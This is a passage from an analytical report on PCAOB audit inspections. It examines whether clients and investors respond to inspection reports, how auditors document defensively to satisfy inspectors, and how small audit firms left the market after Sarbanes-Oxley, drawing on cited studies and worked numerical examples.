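Lennox and Pittman tested this with the 545 inspection reports the PCAOB issued through the end of 2007. For each audit firm, they counted the clients it gained and lost through dismissals in the next 12 months. Their measure is the logarithm of one plus the number of clients gained, minus the logarithm of one plus the number lost, so it is positive when a firm gained more clients than it lost. They did the same for 1,982 peer reviews.

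| Result of inspection or review | Number of reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB: no weaknesses | 248 | +0.091 |
| PCAOB: one weakness | 148 | +0.054 |
| PCAOB: several weaknesses | 149 | −0.022 |
| Peer review: clean opinion, no weaknesses | 1,018 | +0.085 |
| Peer review: clean opinion, some weaknesses | 900 | +0.039 |
| Peer review: modified or adverse opinion | 64 | −0.176 |

The scores fell as PCAOB findings increased, but none of the differences was significant at the usual 5 percent level, whereas all of the differences after peer reviews were. Lennox and Pittman also adjusted for the number of weaknesses expected for a firm's size, looked separately at more serious weaknesses, and dropped reports that the audit firm had disputed. They still found no significant response to the PCAOB's reports.

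Audit firms apparently believed that clients paid attention to peer reviews. Of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion, 18 (69 percent) had a different reviewer the next time, compared with 32 percent of firms with better opinions. The difference suggests that peer reviews influenced clients, but it also shows why critics distrusted a system in which firms chose their own reviewers.

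Lennox and Pittman conclude that outsiders knew less about audit firms under the PCAOB than before, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The gap between the best and worst PCAOB groups is 0.113, with a standard error of about 0.065, so the true gap could plausibly be between about zero and 0.24. The corresponding gap for peer reviews is 0.261. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. The worst peer-review group also contains 3 percent of the reports, compared with 27 percent in the worst PCAOB group, and clients would probably react more strongly to the worst 3 percent.

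Their evidence on what clients cared about is more useful. After peer reviews, clients responded mainly to the overall opinion and to weaknesses in quality control, and much less to weaknesses in individual audits. A PCAOB report gives no overall opinion, and its quality-control criticisms are initially confidential, so the public part mostly covers weaknesses in individual audits, which clients had cared about least.

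### Small audit firms

A client can learn from an inspection report only if it contains accurate information about the audit firm's work. Gunny and Zhang (2013), in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, compared reports with the accounts of the firms' clients for the period inspected. They separated ordinary deficient reports from seriously deficient ones, in which the PCAOB concluded that a client's accounts contained an error.

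Among audit firms inspected every three years, clients had higher abnormal accruals if their auditor's inspection report was classed as deficient or seriously deficient. They were also more likely to restate their accounts if the report was seriously deficient, though part of that link may exist because inspections sometimes lead to restatements. The reports were not associated with how well these firms judged going-concern risk. For firms inspected every year, the measures of audit quality gave conflicting results.

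Clients of small audit firms seem to act on inspection reports that find serious deficiencies. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang (2013), in *When the PCAOB talks, who listens?*, found that clients of triennial firms with such reports were more likely to dismiss their auditor and hire another triennial firm without one. The effect was stronger at companies with independent, expert audit committees or large outside shareholders. The researchers found no evidence that clients used the reports to bargain for lower fees or avoid going-concern warnings, so the companies that switched seem to have wanted better audits.

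This differs from Lennox and Pittman's result partly because they measured the net change in a firm's number of clients. The median firm in their sample had only three clients, and two-thirds of the firms with clean reports had no net change over the year. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang looked at individual clients' decisions, which makes it easier to detect a response and to see which kinds of company respond.

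Brian Daugherty, an accounting professor, told Compliance Week that the smallest firms, typically those with one public client, suffer most from a bad report. They usually lose the client to another small firm that has not had a published criticism.

Investors seem to respond too. When a listed company sells new shares, it usually has to offer them below the latest market price. Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues, in *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting*, studied 864 such sales by American clients of triennial firms from 2006 to 2019. The discount averaged 10 percent and was 1.7 percentage points larger when the auditor's latest inspection report contained deficiencies. A company selling shares with a market value of $20 million would therefore raise about $340,000 less.

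The difference appeared mainly at companies that few analysts followed, where investors had fewer other sources of information. It was also larger at companies that had disclosed weaknesses in their internal controls, and so depended more on the auditor to catch errors. Only reports from the previous two years seemed to matter, although the evidence for this was weak.

Riskier companies may choose weaker auditors and would have to offer larger discounts anyway. Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues controlled for volatility, restatements and many other signs of risk, but some difference in risk could remain. They found no link between discounts and deficiency rates in 2,776 share sales by clients of annually inspected audit firms.

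### After the PCAOB publishes Part II

Lennox and Pittman's evidence from peer reviews suggests that clients should react when the PCAOB publishes Part II, which happens if a firm fails to fix its quality-control faults in time. Earlier research found that clients treated Part II as new and useful information. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports*, based on 158 Part IIs published from 2004 to 2012, reports that most of the auditor dismissals and resignations came within a year of publication. The timing alone is weak evidence that clients were reacting to Part II, since some clients change auditors in any year.

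Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) tested the earlier result by using difference-in-differences to compare changes in audit firms' market shares. They concluded that clients already seem to know about the quality-control criticisms, and whether the firm has fixed them, before the PCAOB publishes Part II. If so, a small reaction on publication day may mean that clients have already acted on the criticisms rather than ignored them. Investors without that private information are still worse off, and the researchers suggest that the PCAOB publish Part II sooner.

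### Investors and clients abroad

Some of the clearest evidence that investors value inspections comes from countries that blocked them. *Market Reaction to the PCAOB's Inability to Conduct Foreign Inspections* reports that share prices of affected companies fell when the PCAOB disclosed that it could not inspect their auditors, and rose when it announced that Britain would allow inspections. As with Chinese shares, these price changes can reflect fears about a company's access to American markets as well as views about its audit.

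Lamoreaux, Mauler and Newton (2020) studied the cost of equity, the return that investors require for holding a company's shares. According to a summary by Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues, foreign companies listed in the United States had a lower cost of equity if their country allowed PCAOB inspections, but what the inspectors found made little difference. Investors seem to have valued the oversight itself and expected it to improve audits, but not to have used the reports to rank auditors.

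The benefit may reach large American companies through component auditors, the local firms that check their foreign subsidiaries. In *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, Chen and Conaway examined whether PCAOB oversight of these firms affects how investors see the whole group's accounts. They conclude that investors consider component auditors when valuing American multinationals. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that companies restate slightly more often if they operate in countries that bar the PCAOB.

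In *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share*, Aobdia and Shroff studied clients' choices by comparing inspected and uninspected foreign auditors. They used foreign auditors because all US auditors of public companies face inspection, as Audit Analytics explains in *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share*. The average inspected auditor's market share rose by between 3.5 and 6.4 percent relative to uninspected auditors. Auditors that inspectors had criticised heavily did not gain market share.

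Clients therefore seem to have used the reports' content, at least to avoid the worst auditors. The gains were larger in more corrupt countries, where companies presumably need an outside body to vouch for their auditors more.

Shroff's 2015 draft comes closest to separating the effects of better accounts from those of greater trust in them. The accruals of foreign companies without a US listing had improved well before the PCAOB published its reports on their auditors, but Shroff found no significant change in the companies' borrowing or investment when the accruals improved. After publication, their long-term debt rose from about 8 percent of assets to 8.9 percent, and their annual investment rose from 4.6 percent of assets to 5.1 percent.

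Shroff argues that companies could borrow more only once lenders had a reason to trust the better accounts. The increase was larger at companies that had trouble raising money, and the effect on investment was stronger at clients of auditors outside the Big Four, which is consistent with lenders learning something new from the report about an unfamiliar firm. Lenders may instead have needed about two years to notice the improvement themselves, and Shroff acknowledges that investors may take several years to do so. According to Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues, the published version (2020) also finds that clients of auditors with clean reports raised more capital. This suggests that lenders and investors considered what the inspections found as well as whether they had taken place.

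### Why the results differ

Inspection reports do not name clients, so an investor in one of a large firm's 1,000 clients learns only that inspectors found faults in, say, 8 of 64 audits, probably not including the one the investor cares about. But 157 of the 545 reports that Lennox and Pittman studied were on firms with a single SEC client, so anyone who knew the client could tell whose audit the inspectors had reviewed. This may be one reason why the smallest firms lose clients after a bad report.

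Size also affects how much a report adds to what people already know. Few investors have heard of a triennial firm with three clients, and a report may be the only independent information about its work. Suppose half of such firms are good, with faults in 20 percent of their audits, and half are poor, with faults in 50 percent. Inspectors read three audits at each firm and spot every fault. A good firm will get a clean report 51 percent of the time (0.8^3), and a poor one 12.5 percent of the time (0.5^3). An investor who sees a clean report should raise the chance that the firm is good from 50 percent to

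0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125) ≈ 80 percent.

The chance falls to about 36 percent after a report with at least one fault. The investor could still easily be wrong about the firm but has learned a good deal.

The Big Four have well-known reputations, and their inspection results are often too close to tell the firms apart. In the 2025 inspections, Deloitte had 3 deficient audits out of 64 and KPMG had 8 out of 64, the widest gap among the four. If both firms did equally good work, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The gap could also come from which audits inspectors chose. Such a gap would give a company little reason to change auditors.

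Until about 2009, reports on large firms did not disclose how many audits inspectors had reviewed, so readers could not calculate a deficiency rate. The number of weaknesses mostly reflected the size of the firm. Reports on firms with one client listed 0.5 weaknesses on average, while reports on firms with at least 100 clients listed 10.5, because inspectors had reviewed many more of their audits. Lennox and Pittman's data end in 2007, whereas studies with later data cover a period when the reports were more informative.

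Reports also appear late. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, the PCAOB took an average of 8.5 months after an inspection ended to issue its report, and delays abroad were much longer. Investors may sensibly discount an old finding that the auditor could already have fixed. Secrecy also gives them reason to discount the reports, because the public version does not let them tell a firm with three isolated mistakes from one whose whole system is failing.

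### What audit committees can learn privately

Audit committees can learn more than the public, because audit firms may show them comment forms, draft reports and unpublished Part II criticisms. The committee of the bank with the untested 2 percent figure could ask its auditor whether inspectors had reviewed the bank's audit, what they criticised and what the auditor did about it. It could also ask whether Part II criticised the way the firm tests estimates across all its clients.

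Some audit committees probably do ask their auditors about inspection findings. In Aobdia's data, clients of the larger firms were more likely to leave after a finding on their own audits, which is hard to explain otherwise unless the audit firms ended the relationship. Buslepp and colleagues conclude that clients know about Part II before its release, which also suggests that private information reaches them.

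However, the committee depends on the firm to disclose its inspection results, and a firm competing for a new client has an incentive to share good results and withhold bad ones. The committee can partly overcome this by asking every bidder for the same documents and treating a refusal as a bad sign, since a firm with good results would usually be glad to share them.

The company's shareholders normally see none of this material. They rely on the audit committee to ask about it and act on the answers, which some committees do better than others. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang found that even the public reports, which any company can read, drew the strongest response where the committee was independent and expert. Private disclosure probably helps companies most when their committees already supervise their auditors well.

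## Auditing for the inspector

Defensive auditing is work that auditors do mainly to pass an inspection and that has little effect on whether the accounts are right. If most of the work auditors added in response to inspections were defensive, deficiency rates could fall without the accounts becoming more reliable.

Much paperwork serves the audit and is not defensive. The PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement could understand what the team did, found and concluded. Partners need such a file to supervise junior staff, and next year's team needs it to understand this year's decisions. The bank auditor's note that 2 percent "seemed reasonable" would not meet the standard, even if the thinking behind it was good. A record becomes defensive when it adds nothing that a competent reader needs, or when it describes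 careful thought that did not happen.

### Why a better file pays

PCAOB inspectors spend an average of about a week on an audit, according to Aobdia, and judge the auditor largely by the audit file. Under AS 1215, the auditor's spoken explanation alone is not enough to prove that the team did the work. Inspectors therefore give little credit for a sound judgment that nobody recorded, and they may accept a weak one documented in a long memo.

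Suppose a memo costs $2,000 to write and changes no judgment, but cuts the chance of a finding from 10 percent to 5 percent if inspectors read that part of the audit. Suppose also that a finding costs the firm and the partner $1 million in extra work and damaged reputation. In the earlier example of risk-based selection, inspectors chose 24 percent of risky audits and 2 percent of ordinary ones, and read three areas in ten. The memo's expected value to the firm is then

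0.24 × 0.3 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $3,600

on a risky audit, and $300 on an ordinary one. The firm gains by writing the memo on the risky audit and not on the ordinary one. Investors gain nothing from it on either.

The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, saw similar behaviour during 40 years at EY. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026) reports that he said firms work out which clients inspectors might choose and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers". These reviews can also help investors if they happen before the auditor signs, because the reviewers can still find an error and have the client correct it. Reviews after signing can do much less for investors who are already relying on the accounts.

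Fear of inspectors might also make auditors avoid good methods that are hard to defend. In the speech *Audit Regulations 2025 & Beyond*, a PCAOB board member describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI to test every entry in a client's books instead of a sample. Inspectors then demand so much detail about the AI model that the firm goes back to sampling, which could make its file easier to defend but its audit weaker.

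### One loan and six extra steps

Fair value is the price an asset would fetch in an ordinary sale today. Auditors find it hard to check when nobody trades the asset. Suppose a listed company has lent money to a private shipping firm, which will pay $600,000 a year for five years and then repay $10 million. The company's managers discount these payments at 8 percent a year and value the loan at $9.20 million. If lenders now want 10 percent from similar borrowers, the loan is worth only $8.48 million, almost 8 percent less.

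An inspector has criticised the auditor's work on such loans, and the team adds six steps the next year.

| Added step | Error it could catch |
|---|---|
| Look up the interest rates on recent loans to similar borrowers | A discount rate that is too low |
| Compare the shipping firm's past forecasts with its later results | Payments that the borrower probably cannot make |
| Check the figures in the managers' model against the loan contract | A wrong payment or repayment date |
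| Record why the team treated some borrowers as similar and rejected others | A poor choice, if writing it down or a reviewer's questions expose it |
| Copy the managers' valuation paper into the file and initial every page | None |
| After reaching a conclusion, add a standard paragraph saying that the team considered contrary evidence | None |

The first three steps compare the managers' figures with evidence the managers did not produce for the audit. The fourth is ordinary documentation, which may improve the decision as well as record it. The last two only protect the file from criticism. An inspector could probably recognise the initialled pages as padding, but might struggle to tell whether the standard paragraph describes real work.

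### What auditors told researchers

Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019), in *PCAOB Inspections*, collected 55 surveys and 20 interviews from auditors of various ranks and firms between 2012 and 2017. The auditors described inspectors as prosecutor, judge and jury. They thought inspections had improved audit quality, but that firms trying to pass them had also turned to managing the impression they made on inspectors and to what the researchers call "functionally stupid" practices, such as documenting excessively and ticking boxes instead of thinking critically.

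Some of these auditors also worried that people were becoming better at audit procedure and worse at accounting. On the shipping loan, for example, an auditor might complete every form without noticing that 8 percent is an odd rate for the borrower. The auditors saw risk differently from inspectors. The researchers attribute this to inspectors thinking in terms of the PCAOB's standards and auditors in terms of their own firm's methods.

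Auditors who respect a regulator's judgment have a reason to follow its advice even when nobody will check. Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019) interviewed 20 experienced auditors for *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process* and found little such respect. The auditors said that wanting a clean report had substantially changed audit procedures and quality control, but they questioned parts of the inspection process and inspectors' expectations. Johnson and colleagues conclude that auditors comply because they fear enforcement, not because they share the PCAOB's view of a good audit. Some interviewees also weighed the costs of complying against the benefits, so compliance might fall if the costs rose or the threat of enforcement weakened.

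Auditors and inspectors disagree particularly about fair values. Glover, Taylor and Wu (2019), in *Mind the Gap*, found that experienced auditors read the standards and weigh evidence on fair values differently from inspectors. Some published deficiencies may therefore reflect a dispute about how much evidence is enough, and auditors who expect to lose that dispute have a reason to add work they consider pointless. In *The Gap between Auditing Experts' Performance and Regulatory Expectations*, a 2015 conference paper, audit partners asked regulators for specific guidance on the evidence, procedures and documents they wanted. Such guidance would reduce the disagreements, but a detailed list of required documents could encourage the box-ticking that other auditors complained about.

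These studies are good evidence that defensive auditing exists, but their interview samples are too small to show how common it is. Hanlon and Shroff's survey of inspectors, whose interest is opposite to the interviewees', gives a broader picture. More inspectors said they often saw extra documentation than said they often saw extra testing, though a majority saw both.

### A critique from 2009

In *Audit Standard Setting and Inspection for U.S. Public Companies*, Glover, Prawitt and Taylor (2009) called how the PCAOB set standards and inspected audits "inefficient and dysfunctional". They blamed the board's early choices, incentives, structure and mix of people, and recommended fundamental change in standard setting, inspection and enforcement.

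Their article is a commentary based on signs of trouble, and it does not measure how inspections affected audits. It also came before most of the research on clients' accounts, including Aobdia's finding that restatements became less likely after inspectors criticised an audit. That finding makes it hard to call inspection dysfunctional as a whole, but it does not rule out inefficiency, because inspections can improve audits and still waste many hours. Glover and Taylor also worked on *Mind the Gap*, so the later paper is not a fully independent source for the same complaint.

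### Did estimates become more accurate?

The most worrying evidence concerns the kind of estimate in the bank example. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?*, Stuber and Hogan (2021) studied the money that banks set aside for bad loans. They measured accuracy by how closely the estimates matched economic reality, and found that the estimates became less accurate, contrary to the PCAOB's goal.

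Defensive auditing could produce this result. Suppose a bank has lost 2 percent of its loans in the past but has just sold its riskiest ones, and its managers rightly expect to lose 1.5 percent. An auditor can support 2 percent with a simple table of past losses, while 1.5 percent requires a judgment that an inspector might dispute. If the auditor presses the bank to use 2 percent, the audit file becomes easier to defend but the estimate becomes less accurate. There are other possible explanations, such as inspectors having concentrated on banks whose losses were becoming harder to predict.

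The evidence on investment assets is more encouraging, at least for those that auditors can check against the market. Accounting rules sort fair values into three levels. Level 1 assets have quoted prices, level 2 values rest on other market data, such as the prices of similar bonds, and level 3 values depend on assumptions that can't be observed directly. In *Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets*, Dee, Gunny and Strawser used share prices to estimate how reliable investors thought these values were. Heavier criticism of fair-value work in inspection reports was associated with higher perceived reliability for level 2 values but not for level 3. Criticism may lead auditors to use market data where they are available, but add little except documentation where they are not. However, the study measures investors' beliefs, so level 3 values could have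 improved without investors noticing.

### Hours, fees and departures

Aobdia reports that audit hours rose 9 percent after an inspection finding, but the data do not divide the hours by task, so nobody can tell how many went into testing the accounts and how many into documenting the work. The same is true of the higher fees that DeFond and Lennox found after critical reports.

The amount of extra work also depends on how firms respond. Suppose an average audit takes 10,000 hours, and a large firm gets findings on 14 of its 1,000 audits. Nine percent more work on those 14 audits adds 12,600 hours. If the firm also requires a form that takes 20 hours to fill in on every audit, that adds another 20,000 hours. Firm-wide changes are the main way inspection can help clients whose audits weren't inspected, but they can also add useless paperwork to every audit.

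The evidence that inspections make staff harder to recruit and keep is weaker. The auditors who spoke to Westermann and colleagues described excessive stress from inspections, on top of the usual pressure over budgets and fees, and some thought it would make talented people harder to recruit and keep. But long hours and better pay elsewhere also lead auditors to leave, and those who blame inspections may be wrong about their colleagues' reasons. Firms could test the claim with personnel records by comparing turnover among staff whose audits the PCAOB picked at random with turnover among staff whose audits it could have picked but did not. The comparison would not capture the strain of waiting for a possible inspection, which both groups share.

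### In defence of inspectors

Auditors have reason to dislike inspection because a finding can damage their careers. A partner who calls a finding a paperwork problem suffers less embarrassment than one who admits to missing a test. When an auditor claims to have done work that is not in the file, an inspector cannot distinguish an honest auditor with poor notes from one who never did the work. If inspectors accepted such claims, auditors would have less reason to do the work.

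The outcome measures also suggest that auditors did more than add documentation. More documentation alone would not have reduced restatements after inspection findings, or led auditors to issue more warnings about internal controls at companies whose accounts later proved wrong.

Auditors' own testimony supports this too. Westermann and colleagues' respondents said audits had improved, and because they had every reason to complain, their view deserves more weight than the same claim from the PCAOB. Former inspectors have also criticized the process. Starling Insights' *Shortcomings in the US PCAOB's Inspection Process* (2023) reports that Eldar Maksymov and Kimberly Westermann surveyed 25 of them, whose experience ran from 2004 to 2021, and identified several ways to improve inspections.

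### Counting errors caught per added hour

Counting the errors that auditors catch with the extra hours would be the most direct way to separate real improvement from paperwork. Suppose a firm adds 40 hours of fair-value work to each of 100 audits, each with one badly wrong valuation, and its auditors used to catch 60 of the 100 errors. If they now catch 70, they have caught 10 more errors in 4,000 extra hours. If they still catch 60, the extra work has achieved nothing for investors, even though the deficiency rate could fall by the same amount as in the first case.

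Firms already keep a record of the errors they find in clients' draft accounts. If they also recorded hours by task, the PCAOB could compare hours and errors found before and after an inspection finding. It would also need to count the errors auditors missed. Clients who expect a stricter auditor may prepare their accounts more carefully, which would leave fewer errors to catch and could make a good audit look unproductive.

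For some assets, researchers can estimate the errors that auditors missed. Stuber and co-authors compared companies' values for individual securities with a consensus of fair values. More than a third of the companies' values differed from the consensus by over 5 percent, which the researchers consider enough for an auditor to investigate. Auditors with more expertise reduced the gaps when the warning signs in their tests were fairly simple. If such gaps shrank after inspectors criticised a firm's fair-value work, the extra hours would have made the figures more accurate. But the consensus can also be wrong, especially for securities that rarely trade.

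Researchers could test the incentive directly by giving many audit teams the same accounts with planted errors and telling half the teams that an inspector would grade their files. They could then compare how many errors each group found and how many pages it wrote.

### Are the published faults minor?

Audit firms have argued privately that deficiency rates rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors cited minor errors they would once have let pass, according to a Financial Times report summarised in CAalley's *Audit firms anticipate lighter US inspection regime* (2026). The board member who imagined the AI case agrees that inspectors dwell on small details, and complains that readers of the reports cannot tell which deficiencies matter to the accounts and that some deficiencies are only differences of professional judgment.

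Some users of the reports have similar complaints. At a meeting of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group in April 2026, Ken Goldman, a former finance chief of Yahoo, asked for a clearer distinction between genuine errors and "paperwork issues", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem*. Diana Glassman, of the investment manager Federated Hermes, called the reports "very noisy". The severity scale that PCAOB staff have proposed would partly address these complaints.

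Logothetis's own criticism is mainly about where inspectors look. Coca-Cola was his client at EY, and he told the same meeting that its greatest accounting risk was income tax, so an inspection of its inventory "would mean nothing". But in June he said, in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, that inspections had contributed meaningfully to audit quality and that reviews of individual files would continue. The PCAOB has asked the public whether it should adopt a formal definition of audit quality, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*. Many documentation faults would look minor under a definition based on accurate accounts, but not under one based on following the standards.

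His predecessor, Erica Williams, took the rise in deficiency rates much more seriously. In *PCAOB Chair Williams Urges Firms to Keep Up Momentum*, she called it unacceptable and said it had put investors at risk. If inspectors apply the Part I.A definition properly, each deficiency means that an audit opinion was unsupported, which is not a minor matter.

Researchers could check whether inspectors began citing trivial faults after the pandemic. If they did, the link Aobdia found between inspection findings and restatements should be weaker for 2021 to 2023, when deficiency rates were high. The PCAOB has the clients' names and could repeat the comparison for those years.

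## Small audit firms that left the market

Inspection can raise average audit quality even if no auditor improves, because weak firms may stop auditing issuers and their clients may move to better firms. Many studies of inspection would miss this effect. Shroff's study of foreign auditors, for example, included only companies that kept the same auditor.

### How departures raise the average

Suppose 100 small firms audit five issuers each. Serious faults occur in 10 percent of the audits by the 80 careful firms and 50 percent of the audits by the 20 careless ones. When inspections begin, 15 of the careless firms give up their issuer clients, and all 75 move to careful firms.

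| | Audits before | Faulty before | Audits after | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 | 40 | 475 | 47.5 |
| Careless firms | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| All firms | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 60 (12%) |

The fault rate falls by a third, even though every auditor works as before. The gain would shrink if the careful firms took on more clients than they could handle, but it would disappear only if their fault rate rose from 10 percent to more than 16 percent.

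The rate depends heavily on which firms leave and where their clients go. It would have stayed at 18 percent if 12 careful firms and 3 careless ones had left and the remaining firms had split the departing firms' clients evenly. It would also have stayed at 18 percent if all 75 clients had moved to the five remaining careless firms.

Inspection may drive out careless firms or merely the smallest ones, depending on the costs it imposes. Suppose each firm earns $10,000 a year from each issuer client and spends $12,000 a year on staff time, insurance and paperwork because it is subject to inspection. A careful firm with three clients would still make $18,000. A careless firm with three clients would also have to spend $25,000 on tests it used to skip, so it would lose $7,000 and leave the market. A careful firm with only one client would lose $2,000 and leave too.

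### More than 600 departures

In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 SEC clients, that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). These firms were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by whether they had avoided the AICPA's peer reviews or failed to comply with PCAOB rules, and by how severe their peer review and inspection reports were.

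Former clients of the firms that left were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from their new auditors. DeFond and Lennox take this as a sign of better auditing and conclude that inspections improved audit quality by giving weak auditors a reason to leave.

Avoidance and non-compliance are the weaker evidence. A firm about to give up its only issuer client had little reason to arrange a peer review or follow a new regulator's rules, so these lapses may have resulted from the decision to leave. The severity of the reports is harder to explain this way, because the reports were based on an examination of the firm's work.

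The extra going-concern opinions could reflect better judgment or just more cautious auditors. Some clients' finances may also have worsened around the time they changed auditors.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors*, tested the same claim using clients' abnormal accruals and restatements. They did not find that the firms that left had done worse audits than the small firms that replaced them.

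Both results could be right. DeFond and Lennox compared the firms that left with firms that stayed, while Fargher and colleagues compared them with the small firms that took over their clients. If clients of weak auditors tended to hire other weak auditors, the firms that left could have been worse than the average small firm but no worse than their replacements. In that case, those clients gained little from the departures.

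The choice of measures somewhat favours Fargher and colleagues, since restatements, unlike going-concern opinions, were among the few proxies that matched inspection results in Aobdia's comparison. But failing to find a difference does not prove that there was none, because errors in the accounts of very small companies may never come to light, which would make a bad auditor's record look clean.

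*Has SOX Enhanced Non-Big 4 Auditors' Ability to Deal with Client Pressure?* gives DeFond and Lennox some support. It examines whether clients had higher abnormal accruals when their auditors depended on them more for income. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors in the lowest of three tiers gave way to clients they depended on, but afterwards they did not. The study traces the low audit quality before the Act to auditors not registered with the PCAOB. If those auditors never registered, much of the improvement came from their leaving the market rather than from firms changing their behavior.

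The studies suggest that many of the firms that left were weak, but the evidence that their clients then got better audits is less conclusive.

### Inspection or the rest of the Act

Fargher and colleagues place the departures between 2002 and 2004. The PCAOB had inspected few small firms by then, so most of those that left had probably never been inspected. Fear of inspection may have driven them out, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required them to register, exposed them to discipline by a new body and limited the other services they could sell to audit clients. Insurers may also have raised their premiums.

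Small firms probably did not leave the market because of the registration fee, which is now $500 a year for most firms, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Amendment Regarding Constructive Requests to Withdraw from Registration*. The time partners spend preparing for an inspection is worth far more.

In an earlier survey by the GAO, Congress's audit office, seven firms planned to stop auditing public companies or greatly cut back within five years. Five said the cost and effort of PCAOB inspections were of very great importance to that decision, and the other two said great importance. This is direct evidence that inspection can lead firms to leave the market, but it comes from only seven firms and does not show whether they were bad auditors or good ones with too few clients to cover the cost.

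Foreign auditors could provide a test. If inspections drive weak firms out of the market, more of them should have left in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections than in countries that refused them.

Firms that leave the market can still audit private companies, whose audits PCAOB inspectors do not review. A firm that withdraws voluntarily can also work on issuers' audits, as long as it does not play what the rules call a "substantial role". If weak auditors look for replacement clients among private companies, losses to those companies' lenders and owners may offset part of the gain for investors in public companies.

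A firm cannot immediately escape discipline by withdrawing, though. The PCAOB can delay its departure by up to 18 months to finish an inspection or investigation, according to the board's *Constructive Requests to Withdraw from Registration* (2024).

### What clients paid and lost

A company that loses its auditor has to find another, explain its business again and perhaps pay a higher fee. Some of the best estimates of these costs concern the largest audit firms. The economists Gerakos and Syverson estimated that if one of the Big Four left the market, weaker competition could raise audit fees by $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion a year, or roughly 3 to 5 percent of the $11 billion public companies paid in 2010.

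Clients would also lose the option of hiring the firm that left, and the estimate counts that loss separately. Companies seem to value being able to stay with the auditor they chose. Gerakos and Syverson estimate that a rule forcing companies to change auditors after ten years would leave them $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion worse off.

These figures do not carry over directly to small firms. When one small firm among hundreds leaves, competition hardly changes, but the departure of 600 could leave some small companies with few willing auditors. Such companies depend heavily on firms outside the Big Four. The Big Four audit 89.5 percent of large accelerated filers, the SEC's class for the biggest listed companies, but only 49.7 percent of all SEC-registered companies, according to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*

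Less competition does not necessarily make audits worse. The same article describes research by Will Ciconte and Andrew Kitto on Big Four audits from 2008 to 2016. They treated unusually high profits that persisted from year to year as a sign of weak competition, and found that audits with more persistent profits took fewer hours and were of higher quality. Ciconte thinks these auditors had developed skills that rivals could not easily copy. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect, and their result is little evidence of what happens when a tiny company can find only one firm willing to audit it.

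Higher audit fees could make a listing no longer worthwhile for the smallest companies. If the audit fee for a company with $2 million in revenue rises from $50,000 to $80,000, the increase equals 1.5 percent of revenue. If the company then leaves the public markets, its shareholders may no longer receive audited accounts. The average fault rate would not reveal this loss. If 25 of the 75 clients in the first example had left the market and only 50 had moved to careful firms, the rate would still have fallen to about 12 percent.

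Some clients may have gained more than they paid. Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues linked deficient inspection reports to a larger discount on share sales. On a $20 million sale, the larger discount would cost a company about $340,000, more than ten times the fee increase in this example. But only companies that raise money would benefit from avoiding the discount.

### Departures since 2022

More recently, two better-known firms, Armanino and CLA, began giving up SEC audits around 2023, according to Going Concern. Both are much larger than the typical small firm, and their reasons remain unclear. Private equity was starting to invest in accounting firms at the time, and the rules do not let a firm owned by outside investors fully absorb an audit practice, so avoiding inspectors may not have been their only reason. An anonymous commenter on the article blames low fees, regulatory scrutiny,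 insurance requirements and partners' personal liability, which is plausible but only one person's view.

The number of firms registered with the PCAOB fell from 1,544 at the end of 2024 to 1,444 a year later, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). Most registered firms do no work that requires registration, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that many auditors left the market.

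| At the end of 2025 | US firms | Non-US firms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 646 | 798 | 1,444 |
| No audits of issuers or broker-dealers, and no substantial role in one | 340 (53%) | 523 (66%) | 863 (60%) |
| Audits of broker-dealers only | 112 | 0 | 112 |

At most 469 firms audited issuers or played a substantial role in such an audit, and 246 firms audited only one to five issuers each. A fall in the number of registered firms may not mean that any firm has stopped auditing issuers.

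Of the firms that withdrew in 2025, 58 percent said they did no work requiring registration, 12 percent cited a merger or closure, 7 percent cited increased regulation, and 20 percent gave no reason. These answers may understate the effect of inspection, since a firm that dropped its last issuer client to avoid inspectors could truthfully say a year later that it did no work requiring registration. The new quality-control standard, QC 1000, may also have encouraged dormant firms to withdraw, because the board did not exempt firms without PCAOB audits until September 2026.

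Departures could also explain part of the fall in the deficiency rate at independent US triennial firms, from 53 percent in 2024 to 32 percent in 2025. Checking this would require the earlier inspection records of the firms that left.

The PCAOB has tried to make it easier for small firms to stay in the market. It launched a web page for them in January 2025 (PCAOB, *All Resources Updates*) and announced online workshops on QC 1000 that July. It also postponed QC 1000 by a year. In June 2026 it created a process for firms to ask how to interpret its standards (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Unveils Firm Consultation Process to Drive Audit Quality Improvement*). This help mainly reduces the work of understanding the rules, which is a heavy burden for a careful firm with one or two clients. It does little for a firm that makes its money by skipping tests, so it could keep good small firms in the market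 without protecting bad ones.

### The 97 registrations

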